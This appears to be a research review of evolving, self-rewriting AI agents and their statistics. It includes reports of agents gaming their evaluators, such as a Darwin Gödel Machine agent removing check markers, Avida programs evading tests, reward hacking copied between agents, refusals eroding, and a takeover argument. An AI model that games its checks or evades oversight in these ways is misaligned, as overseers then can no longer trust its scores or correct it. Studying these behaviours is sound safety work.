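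Random variation in reproductive success makes a population drift as if it were smaller. *Not Quite Lost in Translation* uses an effective size of N/(1 + e²), where e is the standard deviation of fitness divided by mean fitness. Suppose agents reproduce in proportion to their scores and each solves half of all tasks. If the test is a single task, e is 1, and a population of 100 agents drifts like one of 50. With 60 tasks, e is 0.13, and the population drifts like one of 98.

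Noise matters much more when a system simply keeps whichever agent scored higher. If one agent solves 51% of tasks on average and another solves 50%, and each is tested on 60 tasks, the better one wins only 54% of the time if ties are decided by coin flip. Raising that to 90% would take about 8,200 tasks per agent.

### The error threshold and Muller's ratchet

Copying errors can make a population lose its best members even when selection is accurate. Manfred Eigen discovered in 1971 that this can happen abruptly as the mutation rate rises. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains the effect with two types of organism. In one example, the better type has three offspring and the other has two, but mutation affects twice as large a share of the better type's offspring. The better type's mutants become the inferior type, and the inferior type's mutants die.

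If mutation affects 20% of the inferior type's offspring, it affects 40% of the better type's. The inferior type then leaves 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 accurate copies, and the better type leaves 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. At rates of 30% and 60%, they leave 1.4 and 1.2, so the better type disappears even though it still has more offspring. The error threshold lies between these cases, at 25% and 50%. Beyond it, the population survives but consists of the inferior type, which is less fertile and less sensitive to mutation.

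The threshold also limits how long a genetic sequence can be. A formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* implies that a sequence of 100 letters with a tenfold advantage can tolerate an error rate of about 2.3% per letter, if every error is harmful. A sequence twice as long can tolerate only half that rate. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* states that past the threshold in Eigen's model, the population loses the best sequence and drifts among the possible sequences.

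Even below the threshold, a small population can lose its best members by chance. This happens when all the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations leave no offspring or only mutant ones. *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* calls each such loss a click of the ratchet. The population cannot reverse the loss without recombination or mutations that undo earlier ones.

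*A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* estimates the speed of the ratchet for 1,000 plants, each of which acquires an average of 1.116 harmful mutations per generation. If each mutation reduces fitness by 21.2%, the standard model predicts that only about five plants (1,000 × e^(−1.116/0.212)) are in the best class at a time. The estimated time between clicks ranges from 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the assumptions. Larger populations are safer. In the simulations in *Mutation accumulation and fitness effects in hybridogenetic populations*, harmful mutations often became fixed among 200 individuals but only occasionally among 2,000.

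Edited code differs from genes in ways that weaken both effects. A computer can copy a file of any length without errors, and the unedited parent can stay in the archive. An edit usually changes a few chosen places, so a program twice as long does not necessarily collect twice as many errors. Bull and colleagues show that even a little back mutation removes the strict error threshold, because the best type keeps reappearing. In the plant model, recombination at a rate of 6% restores the best class within a generation. An agent system can restore an old file at any time or copy a working function from another lineage.

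Kimura's formula does not transfer exactly either. *From Bad to Good* points out that the formula assumes a mutant lineage does not change again before it takes over or dies out. In these systems, every new agent is an edited version of an earlier one.

A system can restore its best version only if it can identify that version, and noisy scores may place an excellent archived agent in the middle of the ranking. The problem is worse for a system that keeps only its current version, because it may overwrite a good agent with a worse one that scored higher by chance.

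### How much scores vary

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that language models do write useful changes, and that the main obstacle to evolving agents is tests too noisy to identify them. They define the resolution of an evaluation as the smallest real improvement it can reliably tell from noise.

The study tested seven methods with six language models, whose weights stayed frozen. Four of the methods, including GEPA, evolve prompts, skills or memories. The other three, including Meta-Harness, mainly evolve the code and instructions around the model. The four main benchmarks were Terminal-Bench; SpreadsheetBench; ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; and OfficeQA, which asks questions about US Treasury bulletins. Not every method ran with every model, but the study included 1,030 evolution runs and over 2.1 million test attempts.

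A method's score varies for two reasons. The same agent gets different results when it repeats a test, and the same method produces better agents in some runs than in others. Zeng and colleagues write this as

variance of a reported score = σ² + τ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the test noise and τ is the standard deviation in true quality between runs. They estimated σ by retesting each agent up to 16 times. To estimate τ, they compared the average scores of agents from at least eight runs and subtracted the noise remaining in those averages. If σ is 4.0 points and τ is 0.9, for example, the combined standard deviation is √(4.0² + 0.9²), or 4.1 points, which is typical of Terminal-Bench.

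Someone who wants to know whether one finished agent beats its ancestor only has to overcome σ, by retesting both. Comparing two methods also requires several runs of each, because another run may produce a better or worse agent. For a real difference of Δ points, the number of runs per method should be at least

N = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84)/Δ)² × (σ² + τ²).

1.96 is the value for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With Δ = 3.4 and a combined standard deviation of 4.1, N = 2 × (2.80/3.4)² × 4.1² = 22.8, so each method needs 23 runs.

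Zeng and colleagues chose 3.4 points because it was the median lead over the strongest competitor in 171 results from nine papers. None of those results included a variance estimate, and only six were averages over several runs.

| Benchmark | Runs needed, one test per agent | Runs needed, many tests per agent | Chance that single runs identify the best of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 67% |
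| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

A random guess among four methods would be right 25% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, most of the variation is test noise, so retesting helps a lot. On ALFWorld, the runs differ more, so nine runs are needed even with unlimited retesting.

Many of the earlier sections' comparisons between systems also rest on a single run, so a lead of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

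### Useful changes that selection missed

To find out whether useful changes existed, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills after studying attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks. They tested each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The agent's success rate with an average skill was 49.2%. They estimated that choosing the best of the 100 skills for each task would raise this to 61.8%.

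Much of that increase comes from noise, because the highest of 100 noisy estimates is usually too high. The same calculation with 100 simulated skills of equal quality gave 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that some skills really were better, though the difference is modest.

Zeng and colleagues also highlight one skill that scored 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. This is weaker evidence, because a score from 160 pass-or-fail attempts has a standard error of up to 4 points, so the luckiest of 100 equally good skills could have a similar lead.

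A second experiment tested whether common selection methods could find the better skills in another pool of 100. On each task, a selector received one attempt with each skill, and the remaining attempts were used to estimate each skill's true quality. Choosing by the attempts' results picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. GEPA and another method, SkillOpt-Lite, received two attempts and were right 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the full record of an attempt did no better, with accuracies from 45.4% to 49.0%.

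These results are partly due to how little evidence the selectors had. If an agent solves a task 55% of the time with one skill and 45% with another, a single attempt with each will favour the better skill only 55% of the time. A real run usually combines results from many tasks, which provides more evidence for selection.

Retesting agents from complete runs avoids this problem. Zeng and colleagues took eight runs for each combination of two methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, and two models. During these runs, each validation score came from one attempt at each of 18 tasks. Recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points on average, equivalent to less than two tasks. When the researchers tested every version eight times on the same tasks, the changes were between −3.2 and +0.4 points, which showed that the methods had mostly accumulated lucky results.

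The runs also diverged in quality. They all began with the same text, but by the final round the standard deviation between them was 2.0 to 4.9 points, depending on the method and model. Runs could also diverge because each found different improvements, but then the average should have risen. It did not, so the divergence looks much more like drift.

### Large gains from one sentence

Even if noise hides small improvements, evolution should still accumulate large ones. Some papers report gains of 10 to 40 points, and Zeng and colleagues audited the largest of these on 12 benchmarks. For each gain, they picked the rule in the evolved instructions that seemed most responsible and added only that rule, usually one sentence, to the original agent. In 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

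Most of these rules worked because of a flaw in the test. In the version of SpreadsheetBench released with one method, the grader treated any cell containing a formula as empty. GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5% with its original instructions and 64.6% with evolved ones. Adding one sentence to the original instructions, telling it to write calculated values instead of formulas, raised its score to 62.5%. With a repaired grader, the original agent scored 58.0% and the evolved one 64.7%. Across all the tests that Zeng and colleagues repaired, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points.

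On SpreadsheetBench, the size of an improvement also affected whether evolution found it. With the faulty grader, writing values was worth about 30 points, and all eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano found it. With the repaired grader, it was still worth about 6 points, because the software that recalculates the formulas does not support all of them, but 6 points is only two or three tasks in a validation set of 39. Of 12 skills evolved with the repaired grader, only two kept writing values, although six stated the rule.

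Because the researchers chose each rule after reading the evolved text, the audit shows that one rule was enough but doesn't show that the rest was useless. Some gains were real. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several articles, a gain of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair because of better searching. On ALFWorld, two methods that evolve code gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent remembered only its last two steps, and one run gained 29 points by changing only that limit.

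### Where the hypothesis may not apply

The experiments on individual skills used only Terminal-Bench, and the retested runs covered two methods and two models. The evidence that selection fails within a run is therefore much narrower than the evidence that scores vary between runs.

Zeng and colleagues also make an exception for systems that evolve the program that solves a task and score it deterministically. Such a program gets the same score every time, so a lucky attempt cannot make it look better than it is. They note that this kind of evolution has steadily accumulated gains in areas such as code for graphics chips. It is an open question whether resolution limits these systems too, because a small set of tests can still be a poor sample of the work the program will have to do.

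The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents call a language model, so their scores vary. But by He's estimate, the real differences between edits' effects on the score in its main run were about twice as large as the test noise. The system also started with a very basic agent, which left room for large improvements. As an agent gets better, the remaining improvements may become too small for the same tests to detect. Biologists call a similar limit in natural populations the drift barrier. A system with no set end could reach this point and keep rewriting itself without improving further.

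### How memory spreads early accidents

Runs can also diverge when an agent learns from its own past, because an early accident affects what it learns next. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* with two methods that store lessons from completed tasks. They ran each method three times on 12 groups of website tasks, using GPT-5-mini agents.

Scores varied more from run to run with memory than without it in 17 of the 24 comparisons, less in five and equally in two. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with it. A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain, and both methods share a baseline, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

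The order of the tasks also mattered, most clearly on WebArena, a benchmark that roughly progresses from easy tasks to hard ones. In that order, the ReasoningBank method scored an average of 1.5 points above the agent without memory, though the gain was not statistically significant. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, it scored 4.5 points below that agent. An agent that begins with hard tasks has fewer successes to learn from, but the experiment does not establish that this caused the drop.

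The memories contained bad lessons that spread. When a map website failed to load, one agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. This occasionally gave an accepted answer, so the agent stored the method and used it again. The earlier the formula entered memory, the more often the agent retrieved it. Other memories recommended programming interfaces that the agent could not use because it had only a browser.

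Ye and colleagues then gave the model that writes the memories more information, including the grading criteria, error messages from the website and a list of advice to avoid. This recovered 31% of the loss with shuffled tasks. The agent still did worse than one with no memory, so unclear information explains only part of the problem.

### Retesting and finer checks

The simplest remedy is to test more before keeping a change. Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite with 16 validation attempts per task instead of one. The average final score on separate tests rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary agent sometimes became a lucky immortal by getting a chance score that later candidates could not beat, and progress stopped within four rounds. Zeng and colleagues give no estimate of variance for the 3-point rise in the average,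 which is smaller than the differences they say need many runs to confirm.

More detailed measurements may require fewer test runs. A pass or fail result gives little information about how an agent worked, but a program can also record how often the agent tests a file after editing it, or whether it can see the errors when a check fails. The variance from test noise was 13 to 57 times smaller for error visibility than for the final result. With one model, a method lowered the rate of testing after edits by 18 points, a change that did not show up in the success rate.

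Low noise does not by itself make a measure useful for selection, because a measure that hardly differs between good and bad agents also has little noise. An agent that runs more checks may not solve more tasks, and Zeng and colleagues recommend such counts for diagnosis, not for choosing agents.

### Statistical tests for accepting a change

Many systems accept any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a scientist who tests many ideas on the same data and believes every one that appears to work. Each test may be reasonable, but after hundreds of them, some useless changes will have raised the score by luck.

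PACE replaces this rule with a betting test similar to the one He used. The current agent and the edited one attempt the same tasks. The test starts with one unit of money, which grows by half each time only the edited agent succeeds and halves each time only the current agent succeeds. Tasks where both succeed or both fail don't change the amount. The system accepts the edit if the money reaches 20 units and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

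As in He's test, an edit that makes no difference has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the system can stop testing as soon as an edit reaches that threshold. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, the edit needs ten wins.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, that solved school mathematics problems. In one experiment, the prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. The usual rule accepted 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on separate problems. PACE accepted only that removal, and it needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early.

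In another experiment, no large improvement was available. The usual rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run and left accuracy almost unchanged. A simpler paired test did about as well in both experiments, but unlike PACE, it requires someone to decide in advance how many tasks each comparison needs.

PACE's caution can also make it miss real improvements. With 40 tasks, each used once, it accepts an edited agent only if that agent is at some point at least eight tasks ahead. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement of 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average, while the usual rule gained all 18 but also accepted some harmful changes. Most improvements that Zeng and colleagues discuss are much smaller than 18 points.

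At PACE's standard stake, more tasks would not help detect an improvement of 3.4 points. If the two agents get different results on 20% of tasks, the better one wins about 58% of these, but the money tends to grow only if it wins more than 63%. A smaller stake would solve this problem, but even the best stake would need, on average, around 200 tasks where the results differ, or 1,000 tasks in total.

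The 5% limit also applies to each edit separately, so a system that tries 1,000 useless edits could accept up to 50 of them on average, and one that runs without a set end will keep adding to that number. The proof also does not cover how later edits may become adapted to a set of tasks that the system reuses. ZayxShawn also tried a stricter method that limits false acceptances across the whole series of edits, but it sometimes rejected the one real improvement.

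## High scores without the intended behaviour

More careful testing can show that a score has really risen, but not that the agent does what its developers wanted. Selection acts only on the number that the evaluator produces, so an agent that raises this number in some other way leaves as many descendants as one that does the intended task. The faulty graders behind many large benchmark gains were a fairly harmless case, since those agents had mostly adapted to a quirk of the grader. Other programs have scored well while defeating the purpose of the test.

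### Early programs that exploited their scores

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat described in 1983, used heuristics (rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas) and could write new ones. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat eventually found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery. Such tricks were hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards, so Lenat finally put a small part of the code out of their reach.

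*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolving programs that surprised their makers. In several of them, the tests measured something other than what the researcher intended. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, was given a program that sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and because of the way the researchers had written the test, all the competing programs then received perfect scores, including the one that deleted them.

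Charles Ofria wanted to study how the self-copying programs in Avida coped with frequent mutations, without the programs also evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system test each mutant alone and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while, then began to rise again. The test always used the same input numbers, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when those numbers appeared, so they passed the test and still copied themselves quickly outside it.

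Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main world. Programs evolved that only sometimes did the calculations that sped them up. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and could still speed up afterwards. Ofria solved the problem only when he measured speeds in the main world.

Random mutation made a few of these programs behave differently in the test, though none understood it. Ofria's rule deleted the fast programs that behaved the same in the test as outside it, so the test selected for programs that could pass without being slow. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection shows that such cases occur but not how often.

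### A perfect score on hallucination

The same problem appeared when Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to evolve an agent that prevented a kind of hallucination, rather than one that scored higher on coding. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) sometimes wrote out a tool request and an invented result without running the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, though none had run.

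Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned up to one point for a log free of invented tool use. If the log was clean, it could earn up to one more point for using real tools whenever it called the model. The score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. The check relied on markers that the agent's own code attached to real tool use.

Over 150 iterations, the best score an agent reached without cheating was 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use, to make hallucinations easier to detect, and then tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Another agent reached 2.0 after two edits to the original. It had removed the markers that the check relied on, despite instructions not to change them, so the check found nothing wrong even though the model could still hallucinate as before.

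The agents could not see the checking code while they edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of exploitation happened more often when the agents could see the code, although the researchers give no counts. Hiding the code could not prevent exploitation altogether, because the check depended on something the agents could change.

The comments in the offending edit describe it as a switch to a more structured record format, and the model may have intended nothing more. Whatever the motive, an outer loop that returns the highest-scoring agent would have returned this one, and only a person who read the code could tell that the result that scored 1.67 was better.

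### How an unmeasured trait spreads

Selection may change traits that the evaluator doesn't measure, even if nobody can tamper with the evaluator. Suppose some agents are careless and skip safety checks, which lets them finish more coding tasks before the time limit. If the outer loop chooses parents by the number of tasks solved, carelessness will become more common.

George Price published an equation in 1970 that gives the size of such a change. It applies to anything that leaves copies. In the notation of *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), with a small simplification, it is

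w̄ · Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz).

Here z is an agent's value for some trait and w is the number of copies it leaves. A bar means the average over all parents, so Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E is the average over parents.

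For example, a population could contain two careless agents (z = 1), which leave three copies each, and two careful agents (z = 0), which leave one copy each.

| Agent | Careless, z | Copies, w | w × z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The last term is zero because the copies are exact. Dividing 0.5 by the average of two copies gives a change of 0.25, so the share of careless agents rises from 50% to 75% in one generation. Counting the copies directly gives the same result, since six of the eight are careless. If the same advantage continues, the share reaches 90% in the next generation and 96% in the one after.

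The last term covers changes during copying. Suppose edits turn one in three careless copies into careful ones. The offspring of each careless parent then have an average carelessness of 2/3 instead of 1, so w · Δz is 3 × (−1/3) = −1 for A and B and zero for C and D. The average is −0.5, which cancels the covariance, and carelessness stays at 50%. In this example, edits have to fix a third of the careless copies in every generation to keep carelessness from increasing.

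A trait can have a positive covariance with success without causing it. For example, all the careless agents may descend from one careless agent that also wrote a very good file editor. Carelessness would then spread along with the editor, an effect geneticists call hitchhiking. In a small population, chance alone can also produce a covariance.

The covariance can also be negative. In the AIDE² experiment, the final agent exploited a speed test less often than the original, although the outer loop selected only by score. Selection by score doesn't always make undesirable behaviour more common, so its effect has to be measured for each trait and each evaluator.

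*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that the equation is a form of accounting rather than a law of evolution. It splits a change into two parts once the numbers of copies are known, but doesn't predict those numbers. It can support a prediction only if the relationship between a trait and success stays about the same. *Value Dynamics* gives an example from repeated rounds of training in which a judge selected a model's answers. The variety of the first round's answers, and the correlation between the judge's preferences and a given value in those answers, predicted where that value would end up.

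### Safety lost while agents improve

*Your Agent May Misevolve* tested whether agents become less safe as they improve at ordinary work, and called such unintended changes "misevolution". The experiment closest to selection by score used AFlow, a method that searches for better workflows. AFlow started with a single call to the model Qwen2.5-72B and revised the workflow for 20 rounds, and the researchers took the version that did best on short Python problems. They then gave the original and evolved workflows requests for harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

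Nothing in the evolved workflow looked dangerous. It produced three answers to each problem and used another model call to choose among them, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did. However, that call tended to choose the more detailed answer. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages simulating the communication.

A rough calculation suggests that this step could account for most of the lost refusals. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of ending in refusal, independently of the others, all three do so only 4.8% of the time (0.363³). A workflow that returns a refusal only when all three attempts end in one would therefore have a refusal rate close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the match is partly luck. But the example shows how a feature that is useful for coding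 can reduce refusals without any change to the model.

Memory can have a similar effect. In one coding agent, stored strategies lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 99.4% to 54.4%.

The researchers ran 100 rounds of simulated customer service conversations and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The logs support this explanation, but the exact course of the change is uncertain because each test had only ten requests.

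A larger test used 40 situations in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a written history of earlier cases and their ratings. None of the seven models tested acted against the interests of the user or the business without the histories, but with them the models did so in 71.8% of cases on average. In one case, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had earned good ratings told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the histories to suggest the wrong lesson, so the 71.8% figure shows how readily models follow misleading experience and probably overstates how often real experience would mislead them.

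The evidence on tools has a different weakness, because it comes from two tests that do not compare an agent before and after evolution. The first used 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent had a harmless reason to create a tool and then met a similar task where a flaw in the tool could do damage. Eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. In the other test, agents considered software projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code. Even the most cautious model rejected only 7.3% of them, though it rejected 69% when instructed to check for safety. The tests show that models write insecure code and overlook malicious code, and an evolving agent could keep and reuse both for many generations.

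*Your Agent May Misevolve* also examined models that retrain their own weights. Two small models that set themselves coding problems became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. This gradual decline seems different from the sudden change in the customer service agent. Regular safety tests would reveal a gradual decline before it became large, but a sudden one could happen between two tests.

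### Cheating learned from teammates

Bad behaviour can also spread when no agent leaves more descendants than another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them in teams. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Each programming problem included one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

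Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could see the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The cheaters took up the idea but wrote their own versions of the code.

The Price equation helps separate this from inheritance. If we treat each agent in the next round as the successor of the same agent in this one, every agent leaves exactly one successor. The covariance is therefore zero, so selection contributed nothing and the whole increase in cheating falls in the last term. The models' weights were also fixed, so the agents changed only because of what they read.

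Models differed a good deal in how strongly they reacted. In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other models from the same company may behave differently. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues, which found that an earlier Claude model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy teammates' cheats.

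An accepted cheat might act as permission or show a method that works, and the evidence supports both explanations. Among single agents with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without it. That sentence gave them permission of a sort, and it also explains why a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

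Many agents copied cheats that nobody had approved. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat contained information that honest work did not.

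Vaid also tracked how cheating spread through 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network to cheat in every round, and nothing in the record was marked as accepted. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds of the first problem. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

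The habit of cheating seems to persist more when an agent continues in the same conversation than when a new agent receives only its notes. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. The cheating rate was 70% for agents whose first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% for those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

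This matters for evolving agents because many of them pass on code as well as notes. In Group-Evolving Agents and the Mendel Gödel Machine, the agent that makes an edit reads attempts from other lineages. If one of those attempts passed its test by cheating, the agent would see a cheat marked as a success, much as Vaid's agents did, and could write the trick into the child's code. Later agents could then inherit the trick instead of imitating it, and selection could spread it further. Vaid's experiments don't test this step, because the agents did not edit their own code. The experiments also used only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them the first cheat was planted.

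### Traits that spread during training

Selection also shapes the language model inside an evolving agent. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned a high reward more likely. Ways of thinking that often lead to reward become more common, much like a useful trait in a population, although no agent is copied.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model of this process to ask when training produces reward-seeking, which means that a model reasons about how its work will be graded and acts on that. The model extends a standard equation from evolutionary theory, whose simplest form is

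rate of change of p = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀),

where p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, r₁ is their average reward, and r₀ is the average reward of the rest. For a trait that an agent either has or lacks, this is the covariance from the Price equation. The four agents above give 0.5 × 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 0.5, as before. With the same difference in reward, a trait found in 1% of attempts spreads about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them, so a rare habit can stay rare for a long time and then grow quickly.

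The extended model also lets skills improve with practice and carry over between tasks. A trick that suits one kind of task improves mainly with practice on that task, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be useful on all of them. Adding more kinds of task therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, even if it starts out rarer. This result depends on reward-seeking having an advantage on average and carrying over at least as well as the narrower skills. *Physics of RL* calls some of its assumptions unrealistic and recommends testing them in small experiments.

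*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training setups. The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

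Evidence from real models is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the amount or type of training.

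An agent's score may not show that it is relying more on unintended shortcuts. In four test environments built for *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, overstate their confidence in their answers, copy text that automatic graders liked, and alter a score field they could access. In some cases, the ordinary score stayed the same or rose as the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

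### Would natural selection favour harmful agents?

Dan Hendrycks extended this reasoning to AI as a whole in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument starts from Lewontin's conditions. Many developers make AI agents, so the agents will differ. New agents will resemble successful earlier ones, because developers copy what works. Some agents will be more likely than others to be used, copied and kept. If this is true, the population of agents will evolve whether or not anyone intends it to.

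More controversially, Hendrycks argues that deceiving people, gaining power and putting its own survival first will often help an agent spread. Companies and armed forces compete with one another, so those that refuse to use such agents may lose to those that accept them. Over time, the agents best at spreading would become the most common, even if others served people better. If they were also more capable than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

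The main reply is that developers choose which agents to breed. Lehman and colleagues note that selection in software can resemble either animal breeding or natural selection. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is much closer to breeding, and that this kind of selection need not produce selfishness. Farmers who bred from their calmest animals got cattle far tamer than their wild ancestors. If developers keep helpful agents and delete harmful ones, selection should make agents more helpful.

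This is a strong reply for the systems that exist now. In all the experiments with self-rewriting agents described earlier, an outer loop written by people copied the agents, and none could reproduce without it. Parasites spread quickly in Tierra, where programs copied themselves and nobody chose among them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents developed better file-editing tools because the researchers selected for coding.

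Breeders can select only for what they observe. A breeding programme aimed at honesty about tool use would have selected the agent that removed the markers, and Ofria's programs evaded a breeder who was deliberately trying to remove a single trait. Competition of the kind Hendrycks describes also limits breeders' choices. A company may see that an agent cuts corners and release it anyway, because customers reward speed and a rival is about to release something similar. People would still be choosing, but the result might not be what most of them want.

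A separate objection is that natural selection doesn't always favour selfishness, even when nobody controls it. In Tierra, it produced hosts that resisted parasites and programs that could reproduce only next to similar neighbours. In the spatial models of Werfel and colleagues, it favoured organisms that died early. Which traits spread depends on the environment. If customers reliably abandon agents that deceive them, honest agents will leave more copies. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on markets and governments rewarding harmful traits more often than they punish them, which evolutionary theory alone can't establish.

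Whether a harmful trait spreads then depends largely on how well developers can detect it compared with how much it helps an agent reproduce. Suppose carriers of the trait leave 10% more copies per generation than other agents. Starting from one agent in a thousand, they would make up half the population after about 72 generations. If developers found and deleted one carrier in ten each generation, the trait would slowly disappear instead, because carriers would leave only 0.99 times as many copies as other agents (1.1 × 0.9). But it is optimistic to assume a fixed detection rate, because deleting the carriers that are easy to find leaves the others to reproduce. Later carriers may therefore be harder to detect, as happened in Avida.

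## Keeping a self-modifying population under control

Detecting a harmful agent helps only if someone can then limit the harm. When agents rewrite themselves, this means controlling where they run, what they may edit and which versions people adopt. It also means being able to stop the whole process and undo its effects.

### Isolated execution

A sandbox is an environment where a program can run without access to the rest of the computer. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edited themselves and were tested in sandboxes, with strict time limits and limited network access. Hyperagents used similar sandboxes and also limited memory and computation. Its agents had no general internet access but could install common software packages from a mirror, a copy kept for that purpose.

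Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. This is only weak evidence that the sandboxes would stop an agent from breaking out, because no agent is known to have tried. A sandbox's main advantage is that it can block actions nobody foresaw, but every opening in it is a possible route for harm. For example, agents could install malicious code from a package mirror, since agents in earlier experiments rarely rejected software that contained it.

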